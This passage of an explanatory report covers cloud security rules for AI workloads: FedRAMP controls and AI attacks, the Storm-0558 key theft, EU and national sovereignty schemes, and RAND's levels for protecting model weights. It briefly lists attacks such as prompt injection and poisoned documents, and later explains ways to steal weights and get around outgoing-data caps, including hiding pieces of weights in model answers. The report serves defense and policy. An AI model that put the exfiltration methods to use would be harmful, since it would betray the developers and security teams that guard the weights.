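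The words "likely to impact" arguably cover the systems where the developer originally trained the model. Those systems never held this agency's records, but someone who tampered with the model there could change its answers. An agency should still assume that the assessor mainly examined the running service, and ask the developer separately how it protects its training data and weights.

### What the agency still has to do

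The agency's own boundary is wider than the provider's. It also includes the application the agency wrote, the connection to its records system and the way employees log in. Several duties stay with the agency however good the provider is:

- deciding how much harm a leak could do, and choosing a class to match
- signing the authorization and accepting the remaining risk
- making the chatbot respect the permissions on each record
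- deciding how long to keep prompts, and who may read them
- reading the provider's reports and responding to incidents
- testing the chatbot again after a change of model, tool or data source

The permissions are easy to get wrong. Suppose the indexing program runs with an administrator's access and copies every personnel file. If the application doesn't check what each user is allowed to see, any employee could use it to find out which colleagues were disciplined last year. The agency would have exposed its files without any attack, even though its cloud met every FedRAMP requirement.

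### Which AI attacks the controls address

None of the 322 controls on the Class C list mentions AI in its name. Many still help protect AI systems, because most attacks on those systems depend partly on ordinary access.

| Attack | Relevant controls | How much they help |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Multi-factor authentication; monitoring accounts for unusual use | A lot |
| Copying the fine-tuned weights | Least privilege; encryption of stored data; watching for covert transfers | A lot against ordinary intruders, less against a well-funded state |
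| Malicious software component | Supplier reviews; integrity checks; approved software only | A fair amount; only Class D also requires signed components |
| Poisoned document in the index | Integrity checks; logs | Some, if the attacker changes a file after it arrives, but little if the file was bad from the start |
| Prompt injection | Input validation; least privilege | Little to stop it, though narrow permissions limit the damage |
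| Distillation through a paid account | Account monitoring | Little |
| Coaxing private training data out of a model | None directly | Very little |

Input validation is an example of the mismatch. The control works well for a form field that should contain a date, because the software can reject anything else. A chatbot has to accept almost any sentence, so the agency can't write a rule that separates valid questions from hostile ones. Class B doesn't include this control. NIST's unfinished overlays for AI may eventually narrow the gap.

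Narrow permissions protect this chatbot against prompt injection more than the choice of class does, as with the coding agent that reads support tickets. The chatbot should be able to read only records that the employee using it could already open, and it should not be able to send email or change files.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, read the email of senior US officials by forging Microsoft login tokens. When a person logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token that proves who they are and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's keys and could sign their own tokens. Combined with a second flaw in Microsoft's email service, the key could have given them access to almost any account in the world, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*.

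Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes at 22 organizations, affecting more than 500 people. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* names Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China among them. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed suspicious activity on June 15, 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

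The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2021, investigated the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. Its 2024 report found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired long before 2023.

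FedRAMP already required providers to manage their keys, and that control is on all three of today's lists. A control in a provider's documents may still not be working, so agencies need logs good enough for them to notice a problem, as the State Department did.

The Board had no power to punish Microsoft, but the company did respond. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), a Board member's account, describes significant efforts by Microsoft to fix old weaknesses through a program called the Secure Future Initiative.

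In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. This left the Board's investigation of Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies unfinished. The dismissals were a loss for cloud customers, because they cannot easily investigate a provider themselves and the Board had shown that it would publicly criticize one of the government's largest suppliers.

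### Support staff in China

In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department restricts who may handle its sensitive data, so Microsoft hired US citizens with security clearances as "digital escorts" to supervise the engineers. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether an engineer's request was safe. The data included material at Levels 4 and 5, according to The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Uses Chinese Engineers to Maintain Pentagon Systems, Investigation Finds*.

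The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade. Microsoft said it had told the government, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention China-based operations or foreign engineers. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for civilian agencies.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems that same month. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an audit and an investigation, though ProPublica found it unclear who would conduct the audit. In September, the department banned its cloud suppliers from using China-based personnel on its systems and required them to record maintenance by other foreign engineers, ProPublica reported.

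The reporting established a serious exposure but no known theft. A support engineer with enough access could copy an agency's prompts or fine-tuned weights from any class of cloud. A buyer should ask who can reach the system, from which countries and under whose supervision, and get the answers written into the contract.

### Whether faster approval is safer

Slow approval also creates security risks. While a better product awaits approval, an agency keeps using an older one, and some employees paste government data into unapproved tools. FedRAMP (2025) said it was in crisis at the start of fiscal 2025, with final approvals taking one to two years. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. In fiscal 2025, FedRAMP approved 144 and cleared its backlog.

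Automated evidence explains little of this impressive increase. The first 20x pilot had produced only 12 authorizations by then, so most of the 144 came through the older route. That suggests FedRAMP had been slow for reasons other than careful testing.

Supporters of 20x also make a good argument that automated checks are better than written plans and annual audits. A written plan describes what a provider intends, and an annual audit checks it on a few days of the year, while a program that runs every hour can catch a setting that someone changed last night. Providers in the second pilot liked not having to rush through paperwork before an audit.

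Critics can point to FedRAMP's own finding that assessors in that pilot were unsure how deeply to test. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the program received 26 submissions in the first pilot but reviewed only 13 during that phase, partly because of the shutdown. In its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP acknowledged "an absolute barrage of changes" over the previous year. The program was hiring more security engineers, which should help, but reviewers and assessors had to learn new rules while applications increased.

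According to Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*, assessors under 20x verify a service's evidence but no longer give it a pass or a fail, leaving agencies to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Large departments may have the staff to do this, but small agencies may approve a service just because it is labeled "certified".

The two Microsoft failures are a reasonable test of both arguments. Both happened under the older, slower system, so long reviews aren't necessarily careful ones. An automated check on the age of every signing key would have flagged a key from 2016, if Microsoft had included that key in the check. Automation would probably not have exposed the problem with the escorts, which was that they didn't understand what they were watching. A program that confirmed an escort was present at every session could have reported perfect results for ten years.

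Faster approval therefore probably improves security for common services with moderate risks, where the most likely failures are old keys, weak logins and wrong settings, but the case is weaker for the most sensitive systems. There is little data to test either claim. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but Will reports that FedRAMP lacks the data to show this on the Marketplace. Without usage figures, it would be hard to compare how often the newer and older services have incidents.

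An agency that wants a FedRAMP 20x product can protect itself by looking beyond the results of the checks to what each check measures, what would make it fail, and whether the assessor reviewed the code behind it. FedRAMP found that clear failure criteria and code reviews sped up its own reviews, so a well-prepared provider should have these answers ready.

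## Meeting cloud security rules outside the United States

Other countries mostly regulate AI workloads (the computing involved in training, storing or running AI models) through general cloud rules, as the United States does with FedRAMP. Few of these rules mention AI. The main difference is that many governments buy cloud services from American companies and worry that the US government could read their data or cut off their service. Some have therefore adopted sovereignty requirements, which require cloud services to be owned, staffed or located in ways that prevent foreign governments from compelling access.

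### NIS2, the law already in force

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) sets security duties for important companies and public bodies in 18 sectors, including health, energy and digital infrastructure. It generally covers cloud providers and data center operators that have at least 50 employees, or both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Data centers that rent out space without offering cloud services also count, but those a company runs only for its own use do not.

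The directive does not name AI developers. A developer that rents computing resources to customers for running models probably counts as a cloud provider. One that only sells answers from its own model could argue that it does not, because its customers do not control any computing resources.

Covered organizations must manage their risks in at least ten areas, including incident handling, backups, supplier security, fixing software flaws, encryption, staff training, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures. For the larger companies in the most critical sectors, national law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

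The reporting deadlines are short. Suppose a cloud provider learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027 that an intruder has copied a customer's prompts:

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday it must send the national authority an early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity.
- Within a month of that notification it must send a final report with the likely cause. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead.

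Only significant incidents have to be reported. EU rules from October 2024 define these for cloud providers, and the definition includes any complete outage of more than 30 minutes.

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country has to pass its own law to apply it. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries, including France and Germany, that they had not finished. Companies therefore need to read the national law as well as the directive. For a cloud provider, that is normally the law of the country where it has its main EU establishment.

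### The missing certificate

NIS2 requires good security but doesn't create a certificate that cloud customers can look for. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft of a certification scheme for cloud services in December 2020. France and several other countries wanted the scheme's highest level to exclude providers subject to foreign law. Others, including the Netherlands, objected, and a 2024 draft left out that exclusion.

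Six years after the first draft, the scheme still does not exist. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, states that work on the scheme "will resume". The delay matters particularly to France because, under EU law, a European scheme normally replaces national schemes on the same subject. A European certificate without a sovereignty requirement could have weakened the French certificate, which has one.

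The Commission now proposes to separate the two subjects. The certificate would cover technical security, and the new act would cover sovereignty.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission published its proposal on June 3, 2026. It would also speed up the construction of data centers, but the part that affects cloud buyers is a scale of four "Union assurance levels". The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026):

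| Level | Who checks first | Location and staff | Foreign control of the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU; support may come from outside, with safeguards | Allowed, with one condition |
| 2 | An independent auditor | Staff and technical support also in the EU | Allowed if the provider shows that it has prevented foreign access and disruption |
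| 3 | An independent auditor | Staff must be EU citizens | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the country |
| 4 | An independent auditor | At least as strict as Level 3 | At least as strict as Level 3 |

Level 1 excludes a provider if the law of its controlling country requires it to report software flaws to that country's authorities before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws. China has had such a rule since 2021 and the United States has not, so the condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers but not American ones.

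Under an AI-specific criterion that applies from Level 2 upward, nobody may train or fine-tune an AI system on data generated by using the service if a foreign company operates that system. Level 1 has no such ban, so its customers would need one in their contracts.

The criteria cover software but not hardware. A Level 3 cloud could therefore run entirely on American chips, which is realistic, but an export ban on those chips could still stop it from growing. It is unclear whether model weights count as software, since EU law defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. If they do count, a provider that offers an American model at Level 2 would need a plan for switching to another model if the United States imposed restrictions, which would be sensible even if weights don't count.

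Each EU country would assess which public activities using cloud services help preserve "public order", both in NIS2's sectors and in areas such as defense and policing. Those activities would need cloud services at Level 2, 3 or 4, and all other public bodies would need Level 1. If an assessment found a service below the required level, the public body would have at most 12 months to move. Exceptions would be possible if no suitable service existed, a similar tender in the past year had failed, or the cost was disproportionate.

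Auditors would face stricter independence rules than FedRAMP's assessors. The provider would still pay its auditor, but it could not hire one that had audited it under the act in the previous ten years. After the audit, the national authority would have 60 days to review the evidence, and other countries would then have 60 days to object. A provider should therefore allow at least four months between a successful audit and its first sale at Level 2 or above. At Level 1, the authorities would review the provider's own assessment in the same way, except that every country would automatically accept the declarations of small and medium-sized providers.

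Private customers could keep using unrecognized clouds, because only public bodies would have to use recognized ones, but this could change for private operators in critical sectors. Under the Commission's text, these operators may assess their own risks, and the Commission could later make these assessments compulsory. The European Parliament's draft report goes further, toward mandatory sovereignty requirements for private critical operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

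None of this is law yet. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a text, and the act would start to apply a year after it enters into force. Even if they adopted it early in 2027, its duties would not begin until 2028.

### France and Germany

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs SecNumCloud, which sets technical security requirements and a strict sovereignty requirement. Since 2022, a provider must have its headquarters in the EU and store customer data there. A single non-EU shareholder may own at most 24% of the provider, and all non-EU shareholders together may own at most 39%. Independent evaluators test the service, and ANSSI decides whether to qualify it.

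SecNumCloud is voluntary for providers. However, a 2024 French law requires central government bodies and certain state agencies to protect especially sensitive data from foreign access when they put it on a commercial cloud. SecNumCloud is the usual way to show compliance.

Germany's C5 is a catalog of security criteria from the federal cybersecurity office. An accounting or audit firm examines the cloud provider and writes a report. A Type 1 report covers whether the provider's controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report whether they worked over several months. C5 doesn't restrict who owns the provider, but the provider must disclose where it processes data and how it handles government requests for access, and the customer decides whether to accept that. Since July 2025, cloud services that process German health data have generally needed a Type 2 report.

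Under the proposed EU act, national certification schemes would be used at Levels 2 and 3 until the European scheme exists. SecNumCloud is clearly a national certification scheme, but it is less certain that C5 counts as one, because it produces an auditor's report rather than a certificate.

Germany also published a separate catalog for AI cloud services, called AIC4, in 2021. It adds criteria that C5 leaves out, such as robustness against attacks and the quality of training data. AIC4 is voluntary and predates today's chatbots and agents, so an AIC4 report is a useful extra for buyers but not evidence that a service can resist prompt injection.

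### The United Kingdom and Asia

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 cloud security principles, on subjects such as separating customers from one another and vetting staff. They are guidance for choosing a provider and do not lead to a certificate. Customers who follow them find out which country's laws apply to their data, but can still choose a foreign provider. The voluntary UK code for AI covers the AI system itself.

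British law has imposed security duties on most cloud providers since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends similar duties to data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the center only for itself. An AI data center can easily exceed either threshold. As introduced, the bill requires a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72, the same as the first two NIS2 deadlines. Many details depend on later regulations, so operators should check when each duty starts.

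Japan's ISMAP, which began in 2020, is the Asian scheme closest to FedRAMP. Ministries are expected to buy from a list of services that registered audit firms have examined. South Korea's CSAP is more restrictive. Public bodies need certified services, which must keep their systems and data in Korea. The upper tiers also require physical separation from other customers. The large American providers have so far entered mainly at the lowest tier. Singapore's Multi-Tier Cloud Security standard has three levels and is voluntary, although government tenders have required it.

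| Rule | Mandatory for whom | Who assesses | Sovereignty requirement | Specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Medium and large organizations in 18 sectors | National authorities | None | Nothing |
| EU cloud certificate | Nobody; not adopted | To be settled | Dropped from the 2024 draft | Nothing |
| EU cloud and AI act | Public buyers, if it passes | The provider at Level 1 or an auditor above it, then national authorities | Yes, rising with the level | Ban on training foreign AI, from Level 2 |
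| SecNumCloud | Voluntary; in effect, some French state bodies with sensitive data | Evaluators, then ANSSI | Yes, including ownership limits | Nothing |
| C5 | German health data and federal agencies | Audit firms | None, but disclosure | Separate AIC4 catalog |
| UK principles | Nobody | The customer | None, but customers should check jurisdiction | Nothing |
| UK bill | Larger data centers and some IT suppliers | Regulators | None | Nothing |
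| ISMAP | Japanese ministries, as buyers | Registered audit firms | None | Separate government guideline on buying generative AI |
| CSAP | South Korean public bodies, as buyers | A government agency | Data and systems in Korea | Nothing |
| Singapore's standard | Nobody in general; some government tenders | Certification bodies | None | Nothing |

### A French hospital and an American model

Suppose a public hospital in Lyon wants to use an American company's AI model to summarize patient records for its doctors. Whichever cloud it chooses, a French rule requires any outside company that hosts patient data for a hospital to hold a health data hosting certificate, known as HDS, and to store the data in Europe. The hospital should confirm that the certificate covers the AI service itself, because every prompt will contain patient data. A cloud company's certificate may cover storage and databases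 but not yet its newest model service.

The hospital also has to meet EU data protection law, and its duties under NIS2 include checking its suppliers' security. Hospitals are generally not among the state bodies that the 2024 law covers, so this one can probably choose a cloud without SecNumCloud.

**An American cloud in a European region** gives the hospital the widest choice of models, usually including the newest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all hold HDS certificates and have large security teams. Some AI services send requests to other regions when the nearest one is busy, and some keep prompts for a time to let staff investigate misuse. The hospital should therefore choose settings that restrict processing to the EU and prevent retention.

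The hospital's records are still legally exposed because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid order demand data that a provider controls, wherever the servers are. The hospital can encrypt stored records with keys that only it holds, but the records have to be decrypted for a model to summarize them. Protected areas of a processor can keep the cloud company's administrators from seeing the records during that time, but the hospital would need to confirm that this protection covers the AI chips as well as the ordinary processors.

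Some European-controlled cloud providers license American technology. S3NS, which the French defense company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in France and received SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, has been building a similar service with Microsoft's software. French staff run the systems, so a US government order to Google or Microsoft should not expose the patient records.

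The hospital would have fewer models to choose from, because the American developer has to agree to let its weights run on machines that another company operates. New versions are also likely to arrive later. If the hospital's chosen model is available only through a connection to the developer's servers, patient data would leave the protected cloud and the main advantage would be lost. The hospital should get a written answer about where the model runs before it signs. It would also still depend on American updates. If the US government banned them, the service could keep running for a while, but it would gradually become less safe without patches.

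**An open-weight model on a local cloud.** The hospital could rent computing from a French provider with an HDS certificate and run a model whose weights are free to download. The model could still be American. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and the larger can run on a single data center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. No foreign government could order the developer to switch off the hospital's copy, and the developer would never see a prompt.

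The hospital would give up the strongest closed models and take on the extra work of patching the software that runs the model, restricting access to it, logging its use and testing each new version. A large university hospital may have people who can do this, but a smaller one should pay the cloud provider to run the model as a managed service.

The hospital should start by testing whether it needs the strongest model. Doctors could compare an open and a closed model's summaries of 200 old records with names removed, without knowing which model wrote which. They should count the errors that could change a patient's treatment, because a small difference in style doesn't justify the legal risk. If the open model makes no more of these errors, the local cloud is the best choice. Otherwise, the European-controlled cloud is worth paying more for if it offers the right model. The American cloud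 is a reasonable third choice if it processes the data in Europe, the hospital holds its own encryption keys, and the hospital has tested a way to leave.

That last condition would matter more under the proposed act. If France decided that the hospital's records system helps preserve public order, the hospital would need at least Level 2. An American provider could qualify only by showing that it has prevented its own government's access, which the CLOUD Act makes difficult. At Level 3, the Commission would first have to approve the United States as a country that, among other things, cannot compel a provider to disrupt its service. The export controls of June 2026 make that approval hard to imagine. The hospital might then have 12 months to move, so it should keep its prompts, test records and connecting software in a form that works with another model.

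### Protection from governments and protection from hackers

Much of the dispute over sovereignty comes from treating different dangers as one, even though a measure that protects data from a foreign court order may do nothing to stop an attacker with a stolen password.

| Measure | Foreign order for data | Foreign order to cut off service | Hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in Europe | Little help | Little help | No help by itself |
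| European owners and staff | A lot, unless the provider also operates abroad | Some; updates may still stop | Little |
| Keys that only the customer holds | A lot for stored data, less while a model is working | None | Some |
| A downloaded copy of the weights | Keeps prompts away from the developer | A lot | None; the copy also needs protecting |
| Patching, multi-factor authentication, logs | None | None | A lot |

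Foreign governments can also obtain cloud data by hacking, without a court order. A Chinese group did this in 2023 by forging Microsoft login tokens. Better key management would have prevented the attack, but European ownership of the provider would not have.

### The case for sovereignty requirements

Supporters are right that a foreign government could legally compel a cloud provider to hand over data. In June 2025 Microsoft France's head of legal affairs told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened. Amazon reports that since 2020 it has given the US government no business or government content stored outside the United States. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders would struggle to detect secret orders, but the public evidence suggests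 that the power exists and is rarely used against European institutions.

European ownership does not remove the risk completely. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police customer data from servers in France and other countries. The proposed act would address this by requiring European providers, from Level 2 upward, to separate themselves legally and technically from their foreign subsidiaries.

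The argument about dependence has better evidence. The Commission reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Market share alone does not show that anyone will be cut off. But nine days after the Commission published its proposal, a US Commerce Department directive cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models worldwide for 18 days. A hospital in Lyon that used Claude Fable 5 would have lost access even if every server was in France. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* links the act to this kind of cutoff.

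In an earlier and more disputed case, the Associated Press reported in 2025 that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

For AI, interruption of service seems a more pressing concern than secret access. This is a reason to have a second model ready, and it makes a downloaded copy of the weights more valuable than servers located in Europe.

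### The case against

*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google. "Discriminatory" fairly describes Level 3, which excludes providers because of who controls them. Mondaq's article makes the related point that what a provider can achieve depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. But if the danger is an order from the home country's government, the home country is relevant, and good engineering can only partly reduce that danger.

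The proposal also has an industrial aim, which makes it easier to attack as protectionism. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want the act to help Europe's technology industry grow as well as to increase control. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would have to give bidders some credit for contributing to European industry. This credit would not make patient records any safer, and the draft specifies that it cannot decide the contract.

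Cost is a serious objection, though there are few good estimates of it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, let the proposal go ahead but wanted the summary of costs and benefits to include the costs of moving to new clouds, because they affect the total so much. Those costs will vary a lot, since a hospital that rents ordinary servers can move them fairly easily, while one that has built its records system around a single provider's special features may need years. The exception for disproportionate cost would help, but a broad interpretation could let most public bodies keep their current providers.

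Customers did lose choice, at least until recently. In December 2023 France's data protection authority allowed a national health data project to use Microsoft's cloud for three years, but regretted that no provider outside the reach of foreign law could meet the project's needs in time. S3NS's qualification two years later suggests that strict rules can bring new services onto the market. But S3NS's service is built on Google's software, so it only partly reduces dependence on Google.

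Opponents also argue that the largest providers have the most security staff and the best view of attacks. This is plausible for everyday threats, but Microsoft's stolen key and its poorly supervised engineers in China show that large providers can be careless. Locally controlled data centers can be carelessly run too. A fire in 2021 destroyed an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg, and some customers lost data because their backups were in the same place. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data center destroyed a file storage system for civil servants that had no outside backup. These are single incidents, and nobody has published comparable breach rates for large and small providers. A buyer can learn more from a provider's audit report and a test of its backups than from its size or nationality.

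Some critics think the proposal is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for the advocacy group Open Future, Irion (2026) expects it to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as an information security risk. The proposal's text somewhat supports this prediction. An American company's European subsidiary could reach Level 1 without an independent audit if the national authority accepted the company's own assessment and evidence. Level 1 would be enough for every public activity that a government does not link to public order.

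Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecom companies, takes a position between the two. It welcomes common sovereignty criteria but wants them to be "ambitious but proportionate", and it opposes rushing to extend them to private companies. It probably takes this middle position because its members would gain from selling European clouds but would also have to pay for them as critical operators.

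The proposal would work best if governments used the higher levels sparingly and enforced them strictly. Police files and the systems that keep a hospital running in a crisis justify the extra cost of Level 3, but for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, a city would do more good by spending the money on multi-factor authentication.

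## Protecting model weights where cloud rules stop

A cloud authorization covers a service that handles a customer's data, but a frontier model's weights usually exist before any such service runs them. The developer trains them on one cluster, researchers experiment with copies on others, and employees use the model before customers do. The systems used for this work may hold no government data, so they can fall outside the authorization boundary, even though a thief needs to copy the weights from only one of them.

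The most widely used scale for this problem has five levels of security and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND. Meeting FedRAMP's High standard is one item in a long list for the fourth level, so a cloud authorization contributes only a small part of what that level calls for.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These fall into nine groups:

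- running unauthorized code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around the main defenses, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no internet connection
- physical break-ins
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, but eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker.

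The experts judged how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. RAND then assigned each defense to the level where it first becomes necessary, so each level corresponds to a class of attacker and includes the defenses from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, minimum permissions, basic staff training |
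| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, tools that let staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
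| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND calls its lists benchmarks, not a standard, so a developer's claim to have reached SL3 is its own opinion.

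### What developers say about their security

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can reliably stop those insiders and states yet. Its protections are close to RAND's SL3, except that they don't cover the most capable insiders.

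Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, including approval by two people, hardware security keys, and caps on outgoing data. But it redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether, for example, the data cap covers every copy.

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy recommends stronger security for the industry than the company claims for itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations name SL4 and include protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

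OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes encryption, multi-party approval, detailed logs, staff screening and restrictions on outgoing connections. It does not claim to meet any RAND security level, and its security section does not specify which attackers the protections should stop. OpenAI also cites general security audits, which are useful evidence of good practice but do not show that the protections could resist a foreign intelligence agency.

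Outsiders have had to estimate the rest. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of a group working on SL5 made an informed guess that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. That guess is now 18 months old. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, criticized Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it would put into containment and no numerical threshold that its measures had to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitments.

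As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, from Meta and Mistral. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of RAND's national security experts said the public never learned about the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of.

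### Fewer people, and two of them at a time

Most employees who work with a model don't need to copy its weights. A researcher who wants to test a model can send it questions through a program that returns only the answers. RAND recommends making such programs as small and simple as possible, because a flaw in one could expose the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with direct access to model weights. Some insisted on the low tens. Others considered such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical, and it would slow research.

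Two-person approval guards against misuse by people who still have access to the weights. An engineer who needs to move the weights submits a request with a reason and a destination, and a second person, who should not report to the first, checks it. The system then records both names and issues a short-lived key that works only for that transfer. A foreign agency needs to recruit only one person if 300 people can each copy the weights alone. If 20 people have access and every copy needs two of them, the agency has to recruit two, or recruit one and deceive the other. The rule gives little protection if the second person approves everything or if one administrator can switch it off.

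### Confidential computing on AI chips

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area of the hardware. In a typical arrangement:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The AI chip sends that server a signed statement of what it is and what software it has loaded. The signature depends on a secret built into the chip.
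3. The server compares the statement with a list of approved chips and software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the machine's administrator cannot read, and runs the model.
5. The chip encrypts whatever it sends out, including data for neighboring chips that are running other parts of the same model.

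RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on protections in the computer's main processor, and that chip makers generally don't promise to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into one that leaks the weights. Chip makers need years to add new security features, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask now.

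The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes separate hardware modules to guard weights where confidential computing isn't strong enough, such as at highly sensitive national security sites.

### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than a model's written answers, so a developer can help protect the weights by capping how much data may leave the system that holds them.

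Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the cap is 10 megabits per second. A thief using the whole connection would need 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to copy them. The same connection can carry roughly 200,000 English words a second, so the cap need not slow a text chatbot. Images and video would need much more bandwidth.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
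|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 13 minutes |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 3 minutes |
| Training code | 10 megabytes | 8 seconds | Less than a hundredth of a second |

Nine days is enough time to stop the theft only if someone is watching the connection. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone finds them, so defenders who wait for an ordinary security alert could easily miss the theft. An alarm should go off when traffic stays near the cap for an hour or so.

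A careful thief would stay well below the cap. At 5% of it, copying the weights would take about six months, and the extra traffic might look normal. An attacker who controls the server could also hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

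The limit gives no protection if a thief can get around it. A thief could take a tenth of the file from each of ten sites with the same cap and finish in under a day. An administrator could raise a cap that exists only in software, which is why RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4. Someone could also carry out a disk, or find another copy on a system with no cap. As the table's last row shows, no practical cap protects training code or research ideas. RAND later extended its levels to algorithmic insights, which are harder to contain than weights because an engineer can remember them.

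RAND's experts argued heatedly over these caps. Some considered them very useful and nearly painless, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both sides have a point, because the cap slows the developer as well as a thief. A company moving its own one-terabyte model to a new data center would also need nine days, and each exception it makes to the cap gives a thief another way to take the weights.

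### Insider risk

Insiders, including the developer's employees, contractors and the cloud provider's staff, are already inside most defenses. RAND's SL2 does not cover them, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

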